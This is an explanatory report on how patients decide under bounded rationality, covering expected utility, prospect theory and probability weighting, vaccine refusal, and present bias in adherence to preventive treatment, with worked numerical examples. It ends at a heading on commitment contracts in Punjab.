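# Bounded rationality in patients' decisions, and whether health policy should assume rational patients

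## What it means for a patient to be rational

Bounded rationality is choice by people with limited knowledge, attention and computing power. Patients choose under these limits when they decide whether to take a daily pill against a disease they may never get, or whether to have an operation with its own risks, often while ill and short of time. Expected utility theory is the standard account among economists and doctors of how people should make such decisions, and much of health policy assumes that patients more or less follow it. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have collected evidence that people often don't. Whether policy should change as a result depends on what it means for a patient to be rational, which isn't obvious.

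### Expected utility

To find the expected utility of an option, list what could happen if the patient chooses it. Give each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it would be by the patient's own values. Multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. In symbols, for an option A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

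Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of an illness and can either watch and wait or take preventive treatment. The treatment has a small cost even if the illness never comes (side effects, the bother of taking it), and it makes the illness milder if it does come. On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, the patient's utilities are:

| | Stays well (95%) | Falls ill (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
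| Watch and wait | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.980 |
| Preventive treatment | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.971 |

Watching is worth 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.980, and treatment is worth 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.971, so the rational patient watches. Treatment would halve the damage the illness does, but 19 times out of 20 the patient would have the side effects without any benefit. The difference is small, and the two options would be worth the same if the risk were about 9% instead of 5%.

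Another patient might dread the illness more and rate it, untreated, at 0.30. For that patient watching is worth only 0.965, so the rational choice is treatment. Both patients rank the four outcomes in the same order, from well without treatment down to ill without treatment, but they should choose differently because the sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Most decision theorists now read utility as a measure of preference, so a rational patient need not be selfish or even especially interested in health.

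A rational patient holds accurate probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility by their own values. Accuracy is a separate requirement, because many theorists treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, and on that view a patient who is very wrong about a risk can still maximise expected utility.

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that the person can rank all the options consistently. Another, independence, is that a preference between two options should not reverse when both are given the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. For example, a patient who prefers drug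 A to drug B should also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, if the alternative in both cases is no drug.

People readily violate independence, including people who handle risk for a living. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 for a difference under 30 points, nothing for one from 30 to 35, and $75,000 above that. Most chose the certain money. The experimenters then removed the $25,000 for a difference under 30 points from both options, which left a choice between $25,000 for a difference of 30 points or more and $75,000 for one over 35. This time 77% chose the $75,000 bet. Under independence, removing the same payoff from both options should not change anyone's choice, but 53% of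 the managers switched from the first option to the bet.

### Bounded rationality

Experiments like this one are evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but they leave open whether people ought to choose that way. People may also be unable to. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that a person following the classical model would need a definite value for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of all of them, and, for the expected-utility version, a definite probability for each. He found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do these computations in choices of any complexity.

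Simon's alternative was a person who looks for something good enough. Someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. If good offers come easily, the seller raises that price, and if none come, the seller lowers it. A patient with a bad knee who settles on the first treatment that gets them back up the stairs is doing the same. Simon called this "limited" rationality in 1955 and "bounded rationality" in 1957. He called the strategy itself satisficing.

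Simon tried the shortcut on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gives about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he had to examine fewer than a hundred. Doctors also have little time to search. A typical consultation lasts about 11 minutes, with under two free for looking anything up (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017, *Rational decision making in medicine*). Simon also noticed that a chooser may not know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Patients are often in that position. For example, few people asked to rate life with a colostomy have lived with one.

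Some economists have tried to fit these limits into the classical model by including the effort of thinking in what people optimise. On that view, a patient who stops reading after one leaflet is still maximising. Simon objected that people generally don't know how much effort further search would take or what it would gain them, so they can't optimise over it either. He seems right about patients, who can hardly judge the value of information they don't yet have. He also separated the question of how to act sensibly within one's limits from the question of how to widen those limits so as to act better.

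Because of this separation, researchers distinguish three kinds of theory. A normative theory is about how people should decide, a descriptive theory is about how they do decide, and a prescriptive theory is about what helps real people decide better. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares these to arithmetic. The axioms determine what counts as a correct sum, psychologists study how children actually add, and a good way of teaching addition has to respect both the axioms and how children add. Similarly, expected utility might be the right standard for the patient with the 5% risk, but giving that patient the formula might still not help.

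### Prospect theory

The best-known descriptive theory of risky choice is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It departs from expected utility theory in four ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present state, rather than as absolute levels. They show loss aversion, giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. They are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so going from no pain to some pain feels like a bigger change than an equal increase from a higher level of pain. They also act on decision weights instead of probabilities, overweighting small probabilities and underweighting moderate and large ones, with the crossover at roughly one third.

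Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. In a later meta-analysis, the average estimate was 1.97 and the median was 1.69.

Loss aversion and the reference point are enough by themselves to change what the patient with the 5% risk does. Suppose the patient does not distort probabilities but counts losses double. If the patient is in full health and has never had the treatment, every possible outcome is either a loss or no change, so doubling the losses scales both options alike and watching is still the better option. If the same patient is already on the treatment and feeling fine, at 0.98, stopping offers a 95% chance of gaining 0.02 and a 5% chance of losing 0.38. With losses doubled, that comes to 0.019 − 0.038 = −0.019. Carrying on offers a 5% chance of losing 0.18, which comes to −0.018, so the patient carries on. The risk and the utilities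 are the same in both cases, and the choice changes only because the patient starts from a different point.

The result is fragile because it holds only if losses count at least 1.9 times as much as gains, and 1.9 falls between the median and the average of the newer estimates. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated their figure from choices about money, so it may not apply to health.

### Three things "irrational" can mean

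Doctors and relatives call a patient irrational for different reasons. One is that the patient has a false belief. If the patient in the example thinks the risk is 15% when it is 5%, treatment comes out ahead, at 0.953 against 0.940, because the patient has reasoned correctly from a wrong number. Such errors are common. *Boundedly rational patients?* (Stefanescu Schmidt, Bhatt and Sunstein, 2017) reports that patients tend to overestimate their chance of survival, and that they underestimate their own risk of complications even when they judge other people's risk correctly. By most estimates, they also remember less than half of what the doctor told them.

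A patient's choices can also be irrational because they are inconsistent. A patient might choose monitoring on hearing that 95 in 100 people stay well, but choose treatment on hearing that 5 in 100 fall ill. The facts are identical, so no set of values could justify both choices. A choice can also be inconsistent with the patient's own aims. *Physicians' Responsibilities in the Face of Patients' Irrational Decisions* (Lagay, 2003) reports that the bioethicist Dan Brock and the physician Steven Wartman defined irrational choice this way in 1990. Their examples include refusing to accept pain now to prevent much worse pain later, and the conviction that "it won't happen to me".

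A choice can be rational by the expected-utility standard even if other people think it unwise. For example, someone who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may have accurate beliefs and consistent preferences.

Some real cases are harder to classify. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had spent a year in intensive care in England with a rare mitochondrial disease. Her doctors thought she was dying and proposed palliative care. She thought her breathing problems came from long COVID, put her chance of some recovery at no more than 50%, and wanted to try experimental treatment abroad. "I want to die trying to live," she said. In August 2023 a judge held that she lacked the capacity to decide because she did not believe her prognosis. She died the next month. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling.

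Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore (2025), in *Wish to die trying to live*, defend the appeal judges, partly by arguing that hopes and values shape what people believe, so overriding a belief can amount to overriding a value. That seems a good reason to let the patient decide, but a weaker reason to think she was right about the disease, and the appeal judges did not think she was. A patient can be mistaken and still be entitled to choose. Brock and Wartman similarly held that a doctor should try to persuade a competent patient out of an irrational choice, but must respect the choice if persuasion fails.

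### Rational by which theory?

Whether a choice is rational also depends on the standard used to judge it. *Many faces of rationality* (Djulbegovic and Elqayam, 2017) lists more than a dozen theories of rationality relevant to medicine and argues that a choice can be rational under one and irrational under another. Its main example is tuberculosis. The benefit of treating someone who has it is about 33 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, so by expected utility a doctor should start the drugs once the probability of disease passes 3%. Doctors typically wait until it is between 20% and 50%, largely because they would regret an unnecessary treatment more than a missed case. Waiting is a serious error by the expected-utility standard, but may be right under a theory on which rational people act to limit regret.

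Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that dying patients would risk a mistaken referral to hospice only if their probability of death within six months was above 96%. That threshold looks far too strict if the aim is a comfortable last few months, but it makes sense for someone who could not bear to have given up too early.

Djulbegovic and Elqayam conclude that expected utility suits policy, where officials have time and data and are deciding for an average patient, but that other theories may serve better at the bedside. They also object that expected utility leads to overtreatment, because if doctors treat anyone with at least a 3% chance of tuberculosis, most of the people who get the drugs will not have the disease. This objection is unconvincing as it stands. If a missed case really is 33 times as bad as a needless course of drugs, treating about 32 healthy people to reach one sick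 person roughly breaks even. If that seems absurd, the ratio probably leaves something out, such as the cost of the drugs, and should be revised to include it.

Regret is harder to deal with. One could count it in the utilities, since it is unpleasant and patients care about it. But if every feeling about a choice counts, almost any choice would be rational, and the word would no longer distinguish rational choices from irrational ones.

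Expected utility has other challengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to the theory, lists risk aversion among four main challenges, while still describing expected utility as the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends. For health policy there is a more practical reason to start from it, which is that the policies already do. They rely on something close to a rational patient in at least four places:

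- Health economists compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: a year of life multiplied by a weight from 1 for full health down to 0 for dead, or below 0 for states worse than death. They get the weights from people's answers to hypothetical choices, and treat the answers as utilities.
- Guideline writers set treatment thresholds, the probability of illness above which treating beats waiting, on the assumption that patients want whatever has the higher expected utility.
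- Governments and insurers charge patients for care partly so that they will give up the care that is worth least to them. This works only if patients know what the care is worth.
- The law of informed consent requires doctors to disclose risks and leaves the decision to the patient, who has to understand the figures and weigh them.

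## How patients weigh small probabilities

Patients can misunderstand a risk or weigh it wrongly. The patient in the earlier example has a 5% risk of illness, below the threshold of about 9% that would justify treatment, and so should watch and wait. A patient who thinks the risk is much higher will choose treatment, and so will one who knows it is 5% but gives it the weight an 11% risk should have. The doctor sees the same choice from both, but a leaflet with the correct figure would help only the first.

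### Mistaken beliefs

Patients are mostly too optimistic about medical care. *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2015) is a systematic review of studies up to June 2013 that measured what patients expected from a treatment, test or screening programme. It covers 35 studies with 27,323 patients. For 22 of the 34 benefits with usable figures, most patients overestimated the benefit, and for 10 of the 15 harms with usable figures, most underestimated the harm. Only two benefits and two harms were estimated correctly by at least half of the patients.

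These counts leave out the size of the errors, so a patient who was slightly too hopeful may be counted the same as one who was very wrong. There is also less evidence on harms, because 22 of the 35 studies asked only about benefits.

Even a slight error can change a close decision. In the example, a patient who thinks the side effects are half as bad as they are would rate being well on treatment at 0.99 instead of 0.98. Treatment then has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9805, slightly higher than the 0.980 for watching.

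Doctors can't always correct these beliefs. *Clinicians' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests (2017)* reports that clinicians rarely had accurate expectations either. They erred in both directions, but more often overestimated benefits and underestimated harms, as patients do.

### Decision weights

Patients who know the correct probability may still not use it as expected utility theory requires. Tversky and Kahneman measured decision weights in 1992 by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. To the median student, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, although its average loss is $5. A 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although its average loss is $4.

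They summarised the pattern in a formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the true probability, w(p) is its decision weight, and γ (gamma) is a parameter that researchers estimate from people's choices. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls below 1, people increasingly overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

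Falling ill is a loss, so the γ for the patient's 5% risk is 0.69. The weight on falling ill is 0.05^0.69 / (0.05^0.69 + 0.95^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.127 / 1.136 = 0.11, which leaves 0.89 for staying well. Watching then has a value of 0.89 × 1.00 + 0.11 × 0.60 = 0.956, and treatment has a value of 0.89 × 0.98 + 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.960, so the patient switches to treatment.

This calculation uses only part of the 1992 model. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ together with a curve for diminishing sensitivity, in which the pain of losing x dollars is proportional to x^0.88. The curve makes a small certain loss, like the 0.02 for side effects, count for more relative to a large one. With both the weights and the curve, a patient would need to put a weight of about 0.14 on falling ill before treatment looked better, and so would go on watching. One could argue that the patient's utilities already measure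 how bad each outcome is, so adding the curve would count this twice. Whether the patient switches to treatment therefore depends on a modelling choice as well as on the patient's psychology.

### Estimates from health

People may not treat years of life as they treat dollars, so economists have repeated the measurements with health. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, asked 51 economics undergraduates to imagine having one of two diseases without knowing which. The students compared treatments that would leave them with different numbers of years to live, depending on the disease. A 10% chance of the longer life had a median weight between 0.22 and 0.25, and a 10% chance of the shorter life had a weight of about 0.3. Roughly nine students in ten overweighted the 10% chance. Fitting the 1992 formula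 to the answers gave an average γ between 0.67 and 0.71, similar to the estimates for money.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, found a weaker effect. They asked 97 students to imagine living in full health until 70 and to choose between medicines that could add or take away years. The median γ was 0.92 for gained years and 0.84 for lost years. At 0.84, the patient's 5% risk gets a weight of 0.08, which isn't enough to make treatment the better option.

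| Source of estimate | Outcomes | γ | Weight on a 5% risk | Patient's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | Any | 1 | 0.05 | Watch |
| Lipman and colleagues | Lost years of life | 0.84 | 0.08 | Watch |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Lost money | 0.69 | 0.11 | Treat |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto | Years of life | 0.67–0.71 | 0.11–0.16 | Treat |

The range in the last row comes from two ways of reading the curve. One uses the weight at 5%, and the other subtracts the weight at 95% from 1.

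The estimate from Lipman and colleagues seems the best guide to this patient, because they measured losses from a stated reference point, whereas Bleichrodt and Pinto didn't fix one. It is still a rough guide. Neither health study asked about a probability below 10%, so both figures for a 5% risk are extrapolations. The 0.84 is also a median, and 27% of the students had a γ above 1 for losses, so they underweighted small risks.

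Economists also disagree about diminishing sensitivity in health. Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, told 80 students to imagine 30 more years in full health and then offered them drugs that would lengthen or shorten that time. Each further lost year hurt more than the one before, the reverse of what Tversky and Kahneman found for money. Attema, Brouwer and colleagues (2016), in *An elicitation of utility for quality of life under prospect theory*, report the same for losses in quality of life, but Lipman and colleagues found diminishing sensitivity to lost years. If Attema and colleagues are right, a weight below 9% is enough for the patient to switch to treatment, but if Lipman and colleagues are right, the weight must be above 9%. The 2013 experiment doesn't show how people weigh small risks, because every gamble in it was a 50-50 chance.

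Most people in these experiments acted as if a small risk were larger than it is. Whether this pushes a patient towards treatment depends on which outcomes are unlikely. In the example, the illness is the small risk and the side effects are certain. With a vaccine, the serious side effects are also rare, and the formula inflates very small probabilities the most. With a γ between 0.84 and 0.69, a 5% risk counts for about 1.5 to 2.2 times its true size, and a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 would count for 6 to 35 times its true size. The figures for the rare side effect are only an illustration, since Tversky and Kahneman endorsed the formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

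### Probability neglect

The weighting formula assumes that people take probability into account, though imperfectly. Some psychologists think that when an outcome is frightening enough, people more or less ignore how likely it is, a tendency called probability neglect.

In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) compared choices about drugs with choices about money. They asked 23 healthy volunteers how much extra they would pay for a drug that spared them a week of fatigue, insomnia, depression or memory problems. The researchers then used each person's answers to create gambles. For example, someone who would pay $18 to avoid insomnia and $50 to avoid depression might choose between a drug with a 15% chance of insomnia and one with a 5% chance of depression, and also between a 15% chance of losing $18 and a 5% chance of losing $50.

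If the sums are fair equivalents, the two choices have the same structure and should get the same answer. The volunteers gave different answers 46% of the time. Some of that is probably noise, since Suter and colleagues built the pairs to be close in expected value, where a slight inconsistency can change an answer. But the answers also differed systematically, with the odds of choosing the option with the higher expected value about twice as high for money as for drugs. Researchers call this difference the affect gap, because they attribute it to the stronger feelings that side effects arouse.

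Suter and colleagues then fitted a weighting formula with two parameters, one for sensitivity to probability and one for the overall height of the curve. Average sensitivity was 0.77 for money and 0.43 for side effects. With the average values of both parameters, a 5% chance of losing money has a weight of about 0.09, and a 5% chance of a side effect has a weight of about 0.41. At 95%, both weights are about 0.9. For six of the 23 volunteers, the probability of a side effect made almost no difference.

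The volunteers rated the side effects as more upsetting than losing the sums they had named, so the sums may have been too low. However, if every sum were too low by the same factor, the better option would stay the same, so this alone doesn't explain the reversals. The size of the gap is less certain, because the sample was only 23 people and their estimates varied widely. Frank and Pachur (2023), in *Medical Versus Financial Risky Decision Making in Older and Younger Adults*, found the gap again in 100 people aged 18 to 29 and 100 people aged 65 to 80, with no difference between the age groups. That makes the finding more relevant to patients, who are often old.

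People probably seldom ignore probability completely. Lin, Wu and Wu (2015), in *Preferences for Analgesic Treatments*, asked 45 healthy volunteers to imagine severe pain and choose between a strong painkiller and a weaker one with half the risk of an adverse effect. As the strong drug's risk fell from 90% to 30% and then 0.2%, the volunteers chose it more often. Someone who ignored probability would have made the same choice each time.

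### What people look at before refusing a vaccine

Researchers in these experiments infer from people's choices how they used a probability, so the results can't show whether someone read it and gave it little weight or never took it in. Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, recorded what people looked at. They asked 1,200 Americans whether they would accept each of eight real COVID-19 vaccines. The screen always showed the brand, the technology and the country of development. The benefits, the side effects and their probabilities were hidden in boxes that opened only while the cursor was over them.

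Participants also said whether they were against COVID-19 vaccination (365 people), neutral (373) or in favour (462). Fuławka and colleagues deliberately recruited groups of similar size, so the proportions do not reflect those in the population.

| | Against | Neutral | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused all eight vaccines | 62% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Average number of vaccines accepted | 1 | 3 | 5 |
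| Decisions made without opening any box | 18% | 9% | 7% |
| Decisions in which the person saw a side effect but not its probability | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| People who did this at least once | 47% | 40% | 31% |

Neglecting the probability of a side effect was somewhat more common among people against vaccination than in the other groups, but the difference did not appear in every analysis. Neglect was more consistently linked to people's choices. People who saw that a vaccine could cause an extreme side effect, such as blood clots, but not how rarely, were much more likely to refuse it than people who saw both. When the side effect was mild, such as tiredness, people who saw it but not its probability were more likely to accept the vaccine than people who saw both.

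The usual account of probability neglect is that people treat the outcome as certain. This fits the blood clots but not the tiredness. Perhaps people who skip a probability fill in a guess, and the guess is too high for blood clots and too low for tiredness, which is common. If so, some of what looks like neglect is a mistaken belief about the probability, and seeing the figure might correct it.

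Seeing the figures seems to have made little difference to people against vaccination. Fuławka and colleagues fitted a model that separated each person's general leaning from their response to the evidence. Most opponents leaned so strongly towards refusal that a vaccine's properties rarely made them more likely to accept it than refuse it, and further analysis suggested that they ignored probabilities even after looking at them. Neutral people used the probabilities most accurately. People who were against, neutral or in favour all overweighted the small probabilities of side effects and showed loss aversion. Among those who were neutral or in favour, a side effect with the worst possible rating had about four times the influence of a benefit with the best possible rating.

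Ignoring all the information about a vaccine can be reasonable. People in favour of vaccination who looked at none of it accepted vaccines more often than those who looked at some, probably because they already trusted the regulators. People against vaccination may distrust them, and so have little reason to read their figures. Prior knowledge is less likely to explain why participants skipped information, since they did so nearly as often for vaccines not approved in the United States as for approved ones.

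The study found associations, so it can't show that skipping a probability causes refusal. Someone who has already decided to refuse may not bother to open the box with the probability. That seems very likely for the most committed opponents, and less likely for neutral people, whose answers varied more with the vaccine.

### When small risks count for too little

The evidence above comes from people who read a probability. Patients also learn about risk from their own lives and from people they know. In experiments where people learn the odds by drawing outcomes one at a time, they often choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

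Part of the reason is that small samples tend to miss rare events. Suppose the patient with the 5% risk judges it by ten people in the same position. There is a 60% chance that none fell ill, and the patient may then see no reason for treatment. If one fell ill, the risk looks like 10%, which is enough to make treatment the better option. So experience leads most patients to underestimate the risk and a minority to overestimate it, even if they weigh what they have seen perfectly.

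The same thing can happen with side effects. If a drug harms one person in 100, someone who knows 20 people who have taken it has an 82% chance of not knowing anyone it harmed. Fuławka and colleagues cite a study in which vaccine-hesitant adults were more willing to get vaccinated after learning the risks from an interactive simulation than after reading the same figures in a fact box. This would be expected if rare side effects influence people less when they learn about them through experience. But a simulation also makes the probabilities harder to skip, as Fuławka and colleagues point out, so the result doesn't show that people underweighted them.

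Experience can therefore encourage or discourage treatment, depending on whether the rare event a patient has not had is a side effect or the illness itself. A patient who has stopped taking preventive tablets and feels fine has weak evidence that they are unnecessary, while one who has taken them for years without trouble has similar evidence that they are safe. The formula's inflated weights for small probabilities probably apply best to patients making a new decision from a leaflet.

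Some people also give more weight to benefits than to harms. Fernandez, Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments*, asked 425 online participants to play a doctor deciding whether to recommend a treatment for a problem such as poor memory or low mood. Coloured bars showed the chance that the treatment would remove the problem and the chance that it would double its severity. Participants responded slightly more strongly to the chance of benefit than to the risk of harm, the opposite of what Fernandez and colleagues had expected from loss aversion.

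This is only weak evidence against overweighting small risks, since the chance of harm went up to 70% and the participants were choosing for someone else. But it suggests that the aversion to side effects in the vaccine study may not extend to every medical choice.

### What hypothetical choices can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining an illness or a side effect. In choices about money, people mostly don't seem to answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, though economists usually worry that they do. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed experiments that compared paid with unpaid choices and concluded that all the major violations of expected utility appeared in both. Bleichrodt and Pinto relied on such results to defend their use of hypothetical choices, since nobody can actually carry out a gamble over years of life.

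Experiments with small cash payments show that people answer hypothetical questions about small sums honestly, but this is weak evidence of how they would choose if they were ill. Hypothetical answers seem to match real behaviour broadly. In the vaccine study, the number of COVID-19 vaccinations a person had received was among the strongest predictors of their answers. That supports the conclusions about who refuses vaccination, but it can't confirm that a real patient has a γ of 0.84.

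If strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability, studies that use imaginary side effects probably understate this insensitivity, because real side effects are more frightening. But real patients often have days to think and someone to ask. Hypothetical choices are therefore less useful for measuring how much weight a patient gives to a 5% risk than for making comparisons, such as whether the same people treat a 5% chance differently when the outcome changes from money to insomnia.

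Decision weights may also change with a person's circumstances. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, ran an experiment with 479 adults in two poor rural regions of China, many of them over 50. Each participant imagined an emergency in which they had to find either 20,000 or 1,000 yuan within a week. In one region, Yunnan, 82% of those who imagined needing the larger sum then chose the safest of several hypothetical vaccines, compared with 65% of the others. Their choices between money gambles did not change, and in the other, poorer region neither the vaccine choices nor the gambles changed. This was the only effect in four comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But patients often decide about treatment while worried about money, and the estimates of γ for health come from students who were not asked to imagine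 such an emergency.

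## How patients weigh benefits that come later

The side effects of a preventive treatment start at once, but the illness it guards against may be ten years away. So far, this report has calculated expected utility as if both happened on the same day. Many people care less about an outcome the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Discounting isn't irrational in itself, but one form of it leads people to make plans and then drop them.

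### Constant discounting and present bias

The standard economic model is constant, or exponential, discounting, in which each year of delay reduces the value of an outcome by the same proportion. A patient with a discount factor, δ (delta), of 0.95 a year values a benefit of 100 at 95 if it comes in one year and at about 90 if it comes in two. Researchers often express this as a discount rate, here about 5% a year.

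The best-known alternative adds a second number, β (beta), which lowers the value of everything that isn't happening now:

Value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility of what happens today, u₁ of what happens one period later, and so on. If β is 1, this is constant discounting. If β is below 1, the person has present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

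Suppose a pill causes a patient 1 unit of bother on the day they take it and brings 1.3 units of benefit later. The patient has a β of 0.7 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a δ of 1.

| | Bother counts as | Benefit counts as | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 0.70 | 0.91 | +0.21 | Plans to take the pill |
| On the day | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.09 | Skips it |

The day before, the bother and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks both and the benefit is still larger. On the day, β shrinks only the benefit, which can then seem smaller than the bother. With a daily pill this can happen every day, and the patient may sincerely intend every evening to start the next day.

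Mann, Möcker and Grosser (2019), in *Adherence to long-term prophylactic treatment*, derive the general rule that patients plan to take a preventive treatment if the bother is no more than the discounted benefit, but take it only if the bother is no more than β times that benefit. In the example, patients whose bother is below 0.91 take the pill, those whose bother is above 1.3 never plan to, and those in between plan to but don't.

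A patient with no present bias may still skip the pill if they discount heavily. If the patient counts anything a year away at 70% of its value, a discount rate of about 43%, then the benefit, which comes in a year, counts as 0.91, less than the bother of taking the pill. The patient would have made the same decision the day before, because an extra day's delay shrinks the bother and the benefit by the same tiny proportion. Under constant discounting, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so the patient's ranking doesn't change as the dates get closer.

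Expected utility theory doesn't fix how much people should care about next year, so this patient, who made one choice and kept to it, is consistent, though a doctor may think them short-sighted. The present-biased patient is inconsistent because they made two opposite choices about the same pill with the same information. New information can justify a change of mind. A patient who wakes up with nausea, which raises the disutility of taking the pill to 1.5, has a good reason to skip it whatever their β.

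### Discount rates for health and money

Most research on discounting uses money, and people seem to discount health less. In *Discounting health and money*, Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) interviewed 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region. They asked each person to imagine 20 years of mild back pain that pills could relieve for part of the time, and looked for the point at which the person was indifferent between relief before it and relief after it. Someone who doesn't discount would put that point at 10 years. The median discount rate was 2.2% a year. At that rate, the first 9 years of relief are worth about as much as the last 11. For a 20% rise in purchasing power, the median rate was 6.5%, which makes the first 7 years worth about as much as the last 13.

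*Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand* reports similar median discount rates, 1.3% for health and 6.2% for money. In Paris, people's rates for money and health were only weakly correlated (0.22). About 44% of people had a negative rate for health, meaning they preferred relief later. People often prefer sequences that improve over time.

The difference between these rates matters for prevention. If the pill's benefit of 1.3 comes in ten years, it counts as about 1.05 at 2.2% a year, so it is still worth the bother. At 6.5% it counts as about 0.69, and at 20%, which most earlier studies exceeded, it counts as about 0.21. Attema and colleagues think the earlier rates are too high, partly because of how researchers asked the question. Someone with a 5% rate should find $262.50 in a year as good as $250 now, but the extra $12.50 looks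 too small to justify a year's wait. If they are right, ordinary discounting of future health is too mild to explain why the typical patient neglects prevention.

Constant discounting also described about half of the Parisians better than any of the four alternatives that Attema and colleagues tested. We can learn little about present bias from this result. They didn't test the β–δ model, because each person gave too few answers to estimate two parameters. The questions also asked about whole years of relief, so the answers would hardly reflect a reluctance to take this morning's pill.

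*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines direct estimates of β from 86 studies and puts the average at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). Money is a poor test of present bias, since someone who gets a payment today doesn't have to spend it today. A patient feels the bother of a pill straight away, so 0.75 is probably the better guide. At 0.75 the benefit of 1.3 counts as 0.975, which is just too little for the patient to take the pill, whereas at 0.94 it counts as 1.22 and the patient takes it. The bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as real consumption, and taking a pill is more like effort, so the typical patient may be very close to the line between taking the pill and skipping it.

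### Do discount rates predict behaviour?

People who discount the future more tend to look after their health less. Bradford, Courtemanche and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Consumer Behavior*, measured discounting in a representative sample of Americans by offering them real payments. People's discounting predicted how healthy they said they were and whether they smoked or drank, with present bias (β) and long-run discounting (δ) each contributing separately.

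The evidence on medical care is mixed. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Time and risk preferences and the perceived effectiveness of incentives*, cite a systematic review in which diabetes patients with higher discount rates had worse control of their blood sugar. They also cite studies in which people with lower rates were more likely to go for cancer screening, and an analysis of an American survey in which present-biased people with diabetes were less likely to follow care guidelines. In their own experiments, which used real money, older diabetes patients in China with higher discount rates were less confident that incentives would get people to go for eye screening, but present bias made no clear difference. The study measured what patients thought of the incentives, not whether they went for screening.

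During the COVID-19 pandemic, Krawiec, Mizak and colleagues (2022), in *Delay discounting of money and health outcomes, and adherence to policy guidelines*, tested the prediction that people who discount delayed outcomes steeply would adhere less to guidelines on disinfecting, distancing and wearing masks. Their results went against it. One possible reason is that masks and distancing protect other people, and protect the user within days, so adherence may depend little on patience.

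Discount rates can also be correlated with behaviour without causing it. Poverty or illness may lead people to discount the future because it is uncertain, and may also cause them to miss appointments. The studies that infer β from medical decisions avoid the artificial tasks, but they must assume a model of everything else that affects those decisions.

### Foreseeing one's own lapses

How present-biased patients respond to their bias depends on whether they foresee it. Economists use β̂ (beta-hat) for the β that people expect to have when they make a later decision. A sophisticated patient forecasts their bias accurately, so β̂ equals β. A naive patient expects no present bias, so β̂ is 1. A partly naive patient expects some bias but less than they will have, so β̂ is between β and 1.

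In the pill example, the naive patient expects to take tomorrow's pill and sees no need for help. The sophisticated patient knows that tomorrow the benefit will count as only 0.91, less than the bother of 1, and can arrange to lose something worth 0.10 if the pill is still in the packet tomorrow night. Economists call this arrangement a commitment device. Someone without present bias has no use for one, so demand for commitment devices is evidence that people have the bias and know it.

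The partly naive patient can end up worst off. Suppose a patient expects to weight later benefits by β̂ = 0.75 but actually weights them by β = 0.7. The patient expects the benefit to count as 0.975, which is 0.025 short of the 1 needed to take the pill, and stakes 0.03 to cover the gap. On the day, the actual gap is 0.09, so the patient skips the pill and loses the stake.

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, modelled women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram and found evidence of both present bias and naivety about it. A trial in India tested the effects of letting patients buy commitment.

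### Commitment contracts in Punjab

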